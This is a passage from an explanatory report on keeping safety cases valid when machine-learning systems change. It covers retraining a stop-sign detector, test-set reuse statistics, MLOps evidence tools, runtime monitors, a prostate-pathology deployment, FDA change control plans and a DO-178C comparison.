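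A model's errors can also change while its score stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for regression tests, which compare a new version with the old one, to show that performance has stayed the same. Suppose versions 5.0 and 5.1 each miss 40 of 2,000 signs in clear weather, but only 25 of the missed signs are the same. Version 5.1 then misses 15 signs that version 5.0 found. If most of those are beside hedges, the developers have introduced a new weakness.

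Under current practice, the team would repeat all six AMLAS stages for the retrained model. Picardi and colleagues consider this excessive for small changes. They suggest "transfer assurance", in which the developers freeze part of the network, retrain the rest and keep the matching parts of the safety case. This could save work on the old data and the frozen layers. It would reduce testing much less, because a change to the last few layers can alter any of the detector's outputs. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring such models in part.

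The team could also have kept version 5.0 and barred the car from driving in fog. Its clear-weather results would still be valid because the weights would be the same. But the team would need evidence that the car can recognise fog in time and stop safely, and the car would be less useful. Picardi and colleagues say there is no guidance on how to choose between gathering data, relabelling it and restricting the system's use, so the record should explain why the team chose to retrain.

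### Shortcuts, abandoned branches and borrowed models

Teams often skip stages when a change looks small. Developers who alter only the learning rate can reasonably skip the data stage, because the data set is the same. The recorded reasons for other techniques show where skipping work would be unsafe. For example, if the team recorded that class weighting helped in one particular network, developers who move to a new architecture know they must compare results with and without it again.

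A team may also return to a model it abandoned. Suppose the developers dropped a larger detector because it took 60 milliseconds per frame on the car's computer, and frames arrive every 33 milliseconds. A year later, the manufacturer chooses a computer that is three times as fast. The developers can see from the log that speed was the only objection, so the model is worth reviving. They can also see that they trained it on data set 9, before they corrected a batch of wrong labels in data set 10, so they should retrain it before testing it again. If they had recorded only "rejected, poor performance", they might have assumed that the model was inaccurate and ignored it.

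A team that adopts a pretrained model can keep its hazard analysis, requirements and data checks, but it has no results for the new model. If the model's makers trained it on public photographs, and the verification team took some of its test photographs from the same collection, those may have been in the training data. The verification team might then have to replace them, even though the project's developers never had access to them.

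### Why a test set wears out

*Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends using a test set only once and testing a retuned model on new data, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until the score improves may succeed by luck. Under this advice, the team would verify version 5.1 on new pictures instead of the 2,000 foggy ones that version 5.0 failed on, even though reusing those would be simplest.

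For example, suppose a detector must find 95% of signs, and a team has 20 candidates that would each find 94% in the long run. In a test on 2,000 pictures, each candidate has about a 3% chance of scoring 95% or more. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is nearly 50%.

A simple formula shows how the uncertainty grows. Suppose a team fixes *k* models in advance and measures the detection rate of each on the same *n* independent cases. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score differs from its true rate by more than a margin *m* is at most 2*e*^(−2*nm*²). For *k* models, the chance that at least one score is that far out is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to *d*, the allowed chance of error, gives

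*m* = √( ln(2*k*/*d*) ÷ (2*n*) )

In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) use the same relation to calculate how large a test set must be. They warn that the guarantee fails once developers adapt each model to earlier results.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where developers learn only whether each model passed or failed. The model they build next might depend on that result, so each test leads to two possible next models. Over *k* tests, they could have built at most 2ᵏ − 1 different models, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. Replacing *k* with 2ᵏ − 1 gives the last column of the table, for *n* = 2,000 and *d* = 0.05.

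| Models tested | Margin if fixed in advance | Margin if adapted to pass/fail results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 13.5 points |

These margins are cautious because they hold for any detection rate. For one model that finds about 95% of signs, a more exact calculation gives a margin of about one percentage point. The cases must be independent, and 2,000 video frames of 50 signs would not be independent.

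Renggli and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples a team needs to measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. The team needs about 46,000 for one model, 63,000 for 32 models fixed in advance, and 157,000 for 32 models adapted to pass/fail results.

More detailed feedback makes test rankings less reliable. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on four benchmarks for language models. When the attacker received feedback on several criteria, the model ranked first on the test was not the best on separate data in 95% of cases, compared with 49% when the attacker received a single combined score. This is awkward for safety engineers, because developers need to know that a detector failed in fog, not just that it failed.

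In ordinary use, reusing a test set often does much less damage than the theory allows. When researchers made new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new pictures. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. This is reassuring when comparing two models, but a safety claim usually depends on the detection rate itself, and accuracy did fall on the new sets.

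Automated development may also reuse test data more heavily than human developers do. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier per round for 200 rounds, and tested the changes on the same 2,000 or 10,000 cases throughout. They then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate cases. With the worst of the usual selection methods, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The figure was zero with their own method, which reveals only whether a change is accepted and requires stronger evidence as the search continues.

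Requiring stronger evidence makes small improvements harder to detect. Suppose *d* is again 0.05 and the old and new models disagree on 10% of 2,000 cases. By the formula from Sun and colleagues, the smallest improvement that can be reliably detected is about 2.7 percentage points in round 1. By round 50, if the method has accepted five changes, it is about 6.5 points. The final classifiers were still within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. However, the method guarantees only that each accepted version is better than the last, so an accepted version may still not meet a safety requirement.

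Limiting what developers learn from test data is an older idea. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced an algorithm that lets analysts check many models against one test set without overfitting to it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) adapted the approach to medicine, where good test data are scarce, by giving developers only coarse results.

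How useful the stop-sign detector's verification data still is depends on what the developers learned from the failure. If they heard only that version 5.0 had failed, the pictures are still fairly useful, and the team can use a wider margin to allow for a second test. If they saw the pictures, the pictures are now development data. Renggli and colleagues give the used test set to the developers either way and ask for a new one. The verification team could do the same and photograph new signs in fog. It could also keep the old pictures as a regression test, since another failure on them would count against version 5.1, though a pass would add little.

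The verification team can plan for model changes more easily at the start, by dividing its data into sealed batches and deciding how many candidate models to test on each. *The missing link* treats its test sets as independent of the model, which is true only while the developers learn nothing from the results.

### Tools that regenerate evidence before release

A team that retrains every week would struggle to follow every trace by hand. Many teams already use automated pipelines to train, test and release models (MLOps), and researchers have tried to connect the safety case to these pipelines.

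Finding the affected evidence automatically is difficult. Cârlan and colleagues examined 26 methods published between 2000 and 2020 and found them too pessimistic. In their comparison, 17 could flag parts of a safety case that the change had not affected, and only two measured the size of the effect. An engineer who gets too many false alarms has to check them all by hand or may start to ignore them. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that a more recent method still relies on manual inspection to remove false alarms.

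Two methods published in 2022 aim to be more precise about learned components. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find what a change has invalidated. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) focus on arguments about data. Their tool analyses how a change in the expected inputs affects the data sets and performance requirements, then recommends actions for the safety engineer. They demonstrate it on a pedestrian detector.

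Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework, described in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further and puts the whole process in the pipeline. Each safety result is a record that contains the property, the measurement, its value, the conditions and a cryptographic hash of the file tested, so a report on version 5.0 cannot pass as evidence for version 5.1. When a file changes, the software marks it as "dirty" and repeats only the checks that depend on it. A gate then blocks the release if any result breaks the team's written policy.

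The framework can also calculate some new values from old ones. In Zhao's example, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with 95% factual accuracy, and the team adds 2,000 more with 80% accuracy. The pipeline takes the weighted average and records 92%. This works for a collection of documents, but averaging figures for the old and new pictures would not give the miss rate of version 5.1.

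Another of Zhao's rules gives two models that vote together the lower of their robustness scores, which can overstate the pair's robustness. If the models score 0.8 and 0.6, the rule gives the pair 0.6, but the true score could be as low as 0.4 if the pair is right only when both models are right. People therefore have to justify each rule, as well as the limits in the policy. Zhao proposes signed expert reviews for questions that no simple metric can settle. The chatbot is the only case study, its figures are illustrative, and Zhao reports no measured running times or false-alarm rates.

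In *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026) measured the running times of their open-source tool, VNVSPEC. The tool stores requirements as structured files beside the code. Engineers label each test with the requirement it checks, and every run produces a record marked pass, fail or inconclusive. The tool can compare the reports for two versions and list new failures and requirements whose evidence has disappeared. With 10,000 artificial requirements, most operations took less than 0.4 seconds, although loading the file took about 10 seconds. Recording the results of 400 tests added a third of a second.

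Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but VNVSPEC has gaps that matter after retraining. Unlike two older tools, it does not flag a link when the requirement at one end changes. Its evidence never expires, so last year's hardware test can still count as a pass. Its connections to two popular machine-learning libraries record a pass by default without checking the acceptance criteria, so a team has to write that check itself. Arief and colleagues also ran the tool on its own 36 requirements, but found no record of it blocking a faulty change. Its wording checker detected every case in which they removed a requirement's acceptance criteria, but missed all 36 cases in which they added a second requirement to the same sentence.

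*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) outlines a pipeline for driverless trains that covers the whole vehicle. Reassessment takes so long that railway operators normally wait months or years between software updates, but a learned component may need them much more often. In the proposed process, each new model is tested on its own, in simulation and on real hardware. It then runs on a train in "shadow mode", collecting data without controlling anything, before it drives on test tracks. The results go into a safety case drawn in GSN.

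Zeller and colleagues want to automate as many of these stages as possible, but expect people to keep designing the system architecture and to take part in the safety analysis. Independent assessors would still review the safety case before release. The paper is a plan without measurements, which is common in this field. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as release gates and automatic evidence records, and found many prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic conditions.

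Zeller and colleagues also leave open how assessors could reuse their earlier results when a system changes. A pipeline might regenerate all the evidence for version 5.1 overnight, but until assessors have an accepted way to review only what changed, the release would still have to wait for a full assessment.

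## Keeping the argument valid after release

Assessors can only judge a system against the conditions they know about when they approve it. After release, camera mountings work loose, councils change road layouts, and owners move to foggier districts. Any of these can make part of the stop-sign detector's safety case false, even if the model itself has not changed.

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which a team keeps revising with data from operation. For as long as the system runs, the team identifies the main uncertainties in the safety case, monitors data that bear on them, analyses the data to update its confidence in the claims, and responds by changing the system or the argument.

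### From an assumption to a monitor

Engineers can decide what to monitor by asking, for each assumption and side-claim in the argument, what the car would record if it were false. In 2023, Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy described a systematic way to do this. Engineers write possible challenges to the claims, decide what evidence from operation would support each challenge, and set a trigger for it.

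A safety performance indicator (SPI), a term from the standard UL 4600, is a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as collisions or times when a driver had to take over. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting detections with low confidence scores.

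This invented table follows three assumptions about the stop-sign detector through the whole loop.

| Assumption | Monitor | Threshold | Response | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera produces at most 12 pixels of blur at 30 mph | Software estimates the blur in each picture of a sign | More than 1 picture in 1,000 exceeds 12 pixels in a week | Limit the car to 20 mph and inspect the camera mounting | The classifier meets its blur requirement at up to 20 mph |
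| The map check catches 90% of missed signs | Staff review a monthly sample of signs that the detector missed | The map check caught fewer than 90% of them | Update the maps, and keep the car out of districts with old ones | The check catches 90% of missed signs where the map is under a month old |
| Fog in normal use is too thin to defeat the detector | A sensor on the car measures visibility | Visibility falls below 150 metres | The car slows down and asks the driver to take over | The detector meets its requirements when visibility is at least 150 metres |

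The last column is easy to forget. If the manufacturer limits the car to 20 mph but leaves "30 mph" in the claim, the next engineer to trace a hazard through the argument will rely on a statement the company knows is false. The revised claim also needs its own evidence that blur stays within 12 pixels at 20 mph.

Missed signs are harder to monitor than blur because the car has no list of the signs it should find, and a sign that the detector never finds leaves no trace in its output. When the detector finds a sign at 30 metres, software can check the earlier output to see whether it had also found that sign at 80 metres. This reveals late detections, but to find complete misses, the manufacturer needs another source, such as a map or people who watch recordings. Supporting a limit of one miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 signs without a miss. A car that passes 20 stop signs a day would need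 150 days to see that many, so the manufacturer also needs many cars.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

A threshold gives a yes-or-no signal, but a team may also want to know how much a month without violations should add to its confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to calculate this. Subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is what remains. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

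belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as observations accumulate. The 2 is a conventional starting weight, and a larger weight would make uncertainty shrink more slowly.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply this to a detector for the traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. That uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, so they increase it, using their judgement, to allow for doubts about data quality.

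While the car drives, a monitor checks what share of the nearby cones the detector misses in each frame. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of them. After every ten frames, the software updates the opinion by adding the new observations to the old ones. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. The researchers add the penalty because violations should prompt quick action, whereas a lack of violations is only weak evidence that builds up slowly.

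Suppose the opinion before an update rests on the equivalent of 36 good observations and 2 bad ones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the belief that the indicator has failed, and refer to an earlier paper for its formula. The last row assumes the penalty moves a share of the opinion's belief exactly equal to the belief that the indicator has failed, which is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

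| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After ten frames with no violations | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| After ten frames with three violations, before the penalty | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| After the same ten frames, with the penalty | 0.645 | 0.315 | 0.04 |

Without the penalty, belief would return to 0.90 after two clean windows of ten frames. With it, recovery would take 13.

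The experiment took place in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones in one scene, probably because some hid others, belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. Uncertainty turned into disbelief during a drive with repeated violations and into belief during one without violations. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because there were too few observations. The method behaved as intended, but the experiment did not test whether the resulting confidence matches how often the detector fails.

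The choice of indicator matters more than the formula. A detector that missed two out of five cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so hours on a motorway without cones would raise confidence in the detector. A team could avoid this by counting only frames that contain cones.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that they treat successive windows as independent, although ten frames may cover only a third of a second. The simulator also gave them the true position of every cone. They suggest acting on a fall in confidence only if it lasts for a set time, so that the operator does not keep switching a function on and off.

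### Estimating performance by situation

A detector can perform badly in one kind of weather even when overall confidence in it is high. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate opinion for each. When the situation is uncertain, the software divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if rain has a probability of 80% and dry weather 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

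They tried this with an object detector on a public collection of driving pictures.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Herd and colleagues use the fog result as an example of detection that looks adequate but needs more testing. That is an odd reading when the system found only 5 of 22 people. If the true detection rate were 65%, the chance of finding so few would be less than 1 in 10,000, provided the people were in separate pictures. If many were in the same few pictures, the evidence would be much weaker. Either way, the manufacturer has good reason to keep the car out of fog at dawn and dusk until it knows more.

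CUBICS never discounts old observations, which is a serious drawback for monitoring. If a detector finds 95% of 10,000 signs and then, after road signs change, only 80% of the next 1,000, the combined figure is still 93.6%. The number of situations also grows quickly; the stop-sign example in AMLAS had 1,728 combinations of conditions. Many situations will have almost no data, and those that nobody thought to list will not appear.

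### What accuracy leaves out in a hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines Paige Prostate Suite, software that was already on the market. The software analyses digital images of biopsy slides, marks suspicious tissue and suggests a Gleason score, which grades how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. A pathologist makes the diagnosis. The study covered three English hospital trusts, and the safety case describes one of them.

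The team mapped how samples, images and results moved through the hospital. At each point, it asked what would happen if the information were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. It found eight hazards and compared them with the hazard log from the software's development, which had a general entry for wrong grading or measurement of a cancer. The team derived four narrower hazards from this entry. Three concerned a coloured map of suspicious tissue, which could mark too little, too much or the wrong area. The developer had added this map after the version that American regulators approved. The fourth hazard, a Gleason score that differs from the pathologist's, arose from using the detection and grading tools together.

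The hospital had also introduced a new risk. It did not want the software to have direct access to patients' identities, so its systems removed them from the images and restored them when the results came back. A fault in this process could attach a correct result to the wrong patient. The hospital's software therefore creates a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist uses to open the results. The team judged that removing and restoring the identities and adding the link together left the overall risk unchanged.

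A monitor that tracked only the model's accuracy would miss such a mix-up, because the model could be right about every slide. It would also miss changes in how pathologists use the output. In an earlier study, where pathologists did not have the coloured map, the software correctly reported cancer but pointed to a benign area, and a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. Jia and colleagues rate this hazard as negligible now that pathologists have the map, but say they would have to raise the rating if pathologists searched the rest of the slide less carefully. The hospital therefore needs to monitor its pathologists' habits as well as the software.

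Later results from the same deployment suggest that those habits do change. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,049 cases in which pathologists used the software. In 386 of them, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the output. They later changed 21 of these diagnoses, and five of the changes might have affected the patient's care. One involved a tiny area that the pathologist had intended to report as benign. The pathologist had considered ordering another stain, but expected the software to show whether it was needed. The software marked the area as suspicious, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The outcome was good, but the pathologist's first opinion was not fully independent, because the pathologist was already relying on the software when recording it.

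The safety case also lists additional staining as a protection against wrong diagnoses. Once pathologists had full use of the software, the odds that a case needed such staining fell by half or more at all three sites. Browning and colleagues count this as a saving, and it may well be one, but it also means that pathologists use this protection less often. Somebody should therefore check that the tests they no longer order were unnecessary.

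Even the accuracy figures depend on the pathologists. Browning and colleagues compared the software's output with the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing that output. If both made the same mistake, the software would count as correct. Asking pathologists to record a diagnosis before they see the output gives better evidence, but takes time. The third site managed only 11 cases this way before the extra data entry and reviews became too much.

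### Models that a supplier updates

The developer of the prostate software freezes each version at release, and hospitals cannot adjust it. A company that builds its product on a general-purpose model may have less control. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the supplier of such a model may update it without notice. After such an update, the company's test results are for a model that its product no longer uses.

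Their continuous-evolution pattern is a reusable argument for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It has four parts:

- The team followed a formal procedure for controlling changes, including a way to return to the old version.
- The new version is not significantly worse than the previous one on safety tests.
- Safety performance indicators stay within limits that the team declared in advance.
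- Records show that somebody rechecked and approved the revised safety case.

A company that depends on an outside supplier can do the second and third parts itself, provided it knows an update has happened. The first part requires the supplier to keep the old version available. Running a fixed set of test questions every day would help reveal unannounced changes.

Lee and colleagues do not test this pattern on an actual update. Their case study uses a related pattern, which compares a new system with the process it replaces. Two officials normally score each company's bid for a government contract, and in the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 artificial bids, the model's scores were inconsistent with a human's 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5% and conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

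The evidence for this is weak. On 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, but if each bid counts as either consistent or inconsistent, even five inconsistent bids out of 200 would put the upper limit slightly above 5%. Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness, since a model and an official who both favour well-written bids would agree because they make the same mistake. The result applies only to the version of GPT-4o in the pilot, so the government would need to repeat the comparison after an update.

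### Why "no worse than before" is not enough

Suppose the supplier updates the model every few months, and each update raises the inconsistency rate by one percentage point. The government tests each version on 200 bids and compares it with the previous version. A standard statistical test would miss the rise from 3% to 4% more than four times in five. After five updates, the rate would be 8%, but there is about an even chance that all five comparisons would have passed, because each covered only a small change.

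The government would do better to compare every new version with the one it originally approved. Even with only 200 bids, comparing 3% with 8% would reveal the decline about 70% of the time. A fixed limit also helps, because 8% is above the 5% limit whatever the previous version scored. The third part of the continuous-evolution pattern provides such a limit, so a team still needs it when the second part succeeds.

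Larger tests would also help. If the margin for "no worse" is wider than the decline a typical update might cause, most declines will pass the test. The team should therefore decide how much total decline it can accept, and record how much of that allowance each update has used.

### Findings with an expiry date

Approval can also lapse automatically. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lose its status or drop to a lower one until the auditors reviewed it.

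Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each aspect of a company as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the deployed model's behaviour automatically. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. If minor updates counted, findings would expire with each one, but a looser definition would allow the gradual decline described above.

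A finding may need to expire even if the model stays the same, because users can discover better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a general-purpose model. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements of this kind and a set amount of further training. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The developer therefore has to keep testing what people can do with the model after release.

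### Changes approved in advance

Medical-device manufacturers in the United States normally need a new review before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this review would be slow for software that is retrained several times a year. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

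A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated pass limits and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose the maker of a biopsy tool expects hospitals to buy a new type of slide scanner. This invented plan shows what the maker might ask the FDA to approve.

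| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model with images from the new scanner |
| Data | At least 2,000 new slides from four hospitals, with separate slides for testing |
| Pass limits | Finds at least 97% of cancers on images from the new scanner, and no fewer than the originally approved version on images from the old ones |
| Release | One hospital for a month, then the others, with the old version ready to restore |
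| If the model fails a test | Keep the old version and record the failure |
| Outside the plan | Detecting another type of cancer, or reporting results without a pathologist |

In the plan, the manufacturer gives its reasons for the tests before it has any results to defend. The plan also limits the work after each retraining, because the FDA has already accepted the tests and their pass thresholds, though the manufacturer still has to run the tests. For a change the plan does not cover, the manufacturer must follow the usual process for deciding whether it needs a new submission.

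The rules also offer some protection against gradual decline. Many medical devices reach the American market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version updated under the plan.

Such a plan suits a manufacturer that controls its own training. A manufacturer that builds on an outside supplier's model could commit to testing every new version, but it could hardly describe in advance what the supplier will change or which data the supplier will use. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes to the device. If a hospital removes patients' identities from the images, as the English hospital did, the hospital itself has to analyse the effect on safety.

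## A matched comparison with a fixed-process standard for conventional software

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer proposes the tests and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. Companies that write software for airliners usually work from an existing list in the guideline DO-178C. In 2013, Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York published *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, which compares DO-178C with a safety case by applying both to the same aircraft wheel-brake software.

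### Levels, objectives and test coverage

Safety engineers first work out the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned, and assign the software a level from A to E on that basis. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B and 62 at C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
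|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent safe flight and landing | 71 | Each condition must affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must come out both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No rule |

Most objectives in DO-178C describe a result, such as "High-level requirements are verifiable", and leave the method open. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out that the standard's activities are only suggestions, which a developer can replace if the regulator agrees. The objectives are much less negotiable. EASA, the European regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules, but expects a developer who chooses it to satisfy every objective for the software's level (*AMC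 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*).

The strictest test rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only to Level A. A condition is a single true-or-false statement, and a decision combines conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision by itself. In an invented example, the software should apply the brakes only if the pilot is pressing the pedal and either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels or the wheels are spinning.

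| Test | Pedal pressed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedal, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spin. The result changes within each pair, so these four tests satisfy the rule. For Level C, test 1 might be enough, since it could run every statement in a simple version of this code. Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy Level B. However, if the programmer wrote "wheels not spinning" by mistake, tests 1 and 2 would still give the correct result, while tests 3 and 4 would both expose the error.

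The toolmaker LDRA explains that a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under this rule, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why aviation relies on such rules. Nobody had found an objective measure of software quality, and testers cannot try every input, so coverage gives them a way to decide when they have tested enough. Coverage cannot show that the requirements are right. For example, if the brakes should also stay off while the engines are at take-off power, but neither the requirements nor the code includes this condition, the tests can reach full coverage without revealing the omission.

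### The wheel-braking study

The York researchers worked through both approaches themselves and used their own judgment to compare the results on five criteria: clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort. They used a questionnaire to check the criteria with two representatives of regulators and assessors and with five developers.

The difference is easiest to see in the review of the low-level design. In DO-178C, low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them, and a reviewer compares them with the high-level requirements. The safety-case entries in the table are invented examples of what a developer might write.

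| Question | DO-178C | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement does the review support? | The low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones | The low-level design never commands braking before touchdown |
| Why does the developer do it? | The objective applies at Levels A, B and C | A timing error in the design could lock the wheels at touchdown, and tests might not reproduce the timing |
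| Why is the review good enough? | The reader has to infer this from the objectives as a whole | A confidence argument covers the reviewers' skill, their checklist and the errors they have found before |
| Must the reviewer be independent? | Yes, at Levels A and B | The developer decides and defends the decision |

The engineer may carry out the same review in both cases. DO-178C lets an assessor quickly confirm that the review took place and met the objective, while the safety case also shows which hazard becomes more likely if the review was poor.

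This is why the safety case did better on rationale. It also affects clarity, because each DO-178C objective is easy to find but the reader has to work out how the objectives together make the brakes safe. For review, the comparison is more even. An explicit argument gives assessors more to challenge, but they may judge such arguments inconsistently, and they must first understand an argument written for one aircraft, whereas DO-178C assessors use a list they already know.

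DO-178C is more predictable than a safety case. Its users know the objectives before they spend any money, whereas a safety case developer may learn late in the project that the regulator finds the argument too weak. The York researchers suggest that argument patterns could reduce this problem. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011), which they cite, reports two real-world case studies of York's patterns. This evidence comes from the same research group, and two cases are too few to show that regulators would become more predictable.

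The comparison of effort is the weakest part of the study. Writing and maintaining a safety argument takes time, but DO-178C may require a developer to produce evidence that has little to do with the hazards of a particular system. The researchers did not measure hours or costs, so the study cannot show which approach takes less time or money.

### Hazards that arise inside the software

The comparison also revealed a gap in hazard analysis. In the safety case, developers look for new hazards at each stage of the software design. DO-178C does not require hazard analysis at the software level, because its users are supposed to receive safe requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft and then implement them correctly.

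Suppose the wheel-speed sensors are noisy, and the brake developers decide to average the readings over half a second. The aircraft's requirements do not mention averaging. It smooths the signal but delays the software's response when a wheel starts to skid. DO-178C provides some protection, because developers must pass any requirement they add, called a derived requirement, to the aircraft's safety engineers. But if the developers regard the averaging as a design detail, they may never pass it on.

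Holloway and Graydon defend this division of labour. They argue that software is safe if it meets requirements that include everything necessary for safety, and that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware that it relies on a separate safety process. The argument is valid, but its condition is hard to meet. Holloway and Graydon themselves wonder whether the two processes can stay separate as software performs more aircraft functions. The York finding is therefore a fair criticism of DO-178C used alone, but a weaker criticism of aviation rules as a whole.

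Apart from this gap, the researchers found that the evidence produced for DO-178C could support a safety case if somebody stated the reasons for it. The brake developers could keep their reviews, tests and traces, add an analysis of software hazards, and write the argument that connects them. Kelly (2014) returned to the point a year later in *Software Certification*, criticising both engineers who rely on standards alone and those who write safety cases while ignoring the experience that standards contain.

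### How much weight the study can bear

All four researchers work on safety cases, and Kelly helped to develop GSN. They also chose the criteria, and "rationale" is almost bound to favour a method designed to record it. Their most credible findings are probably those that go against their own interest, such as that DO-178C is more predictable.

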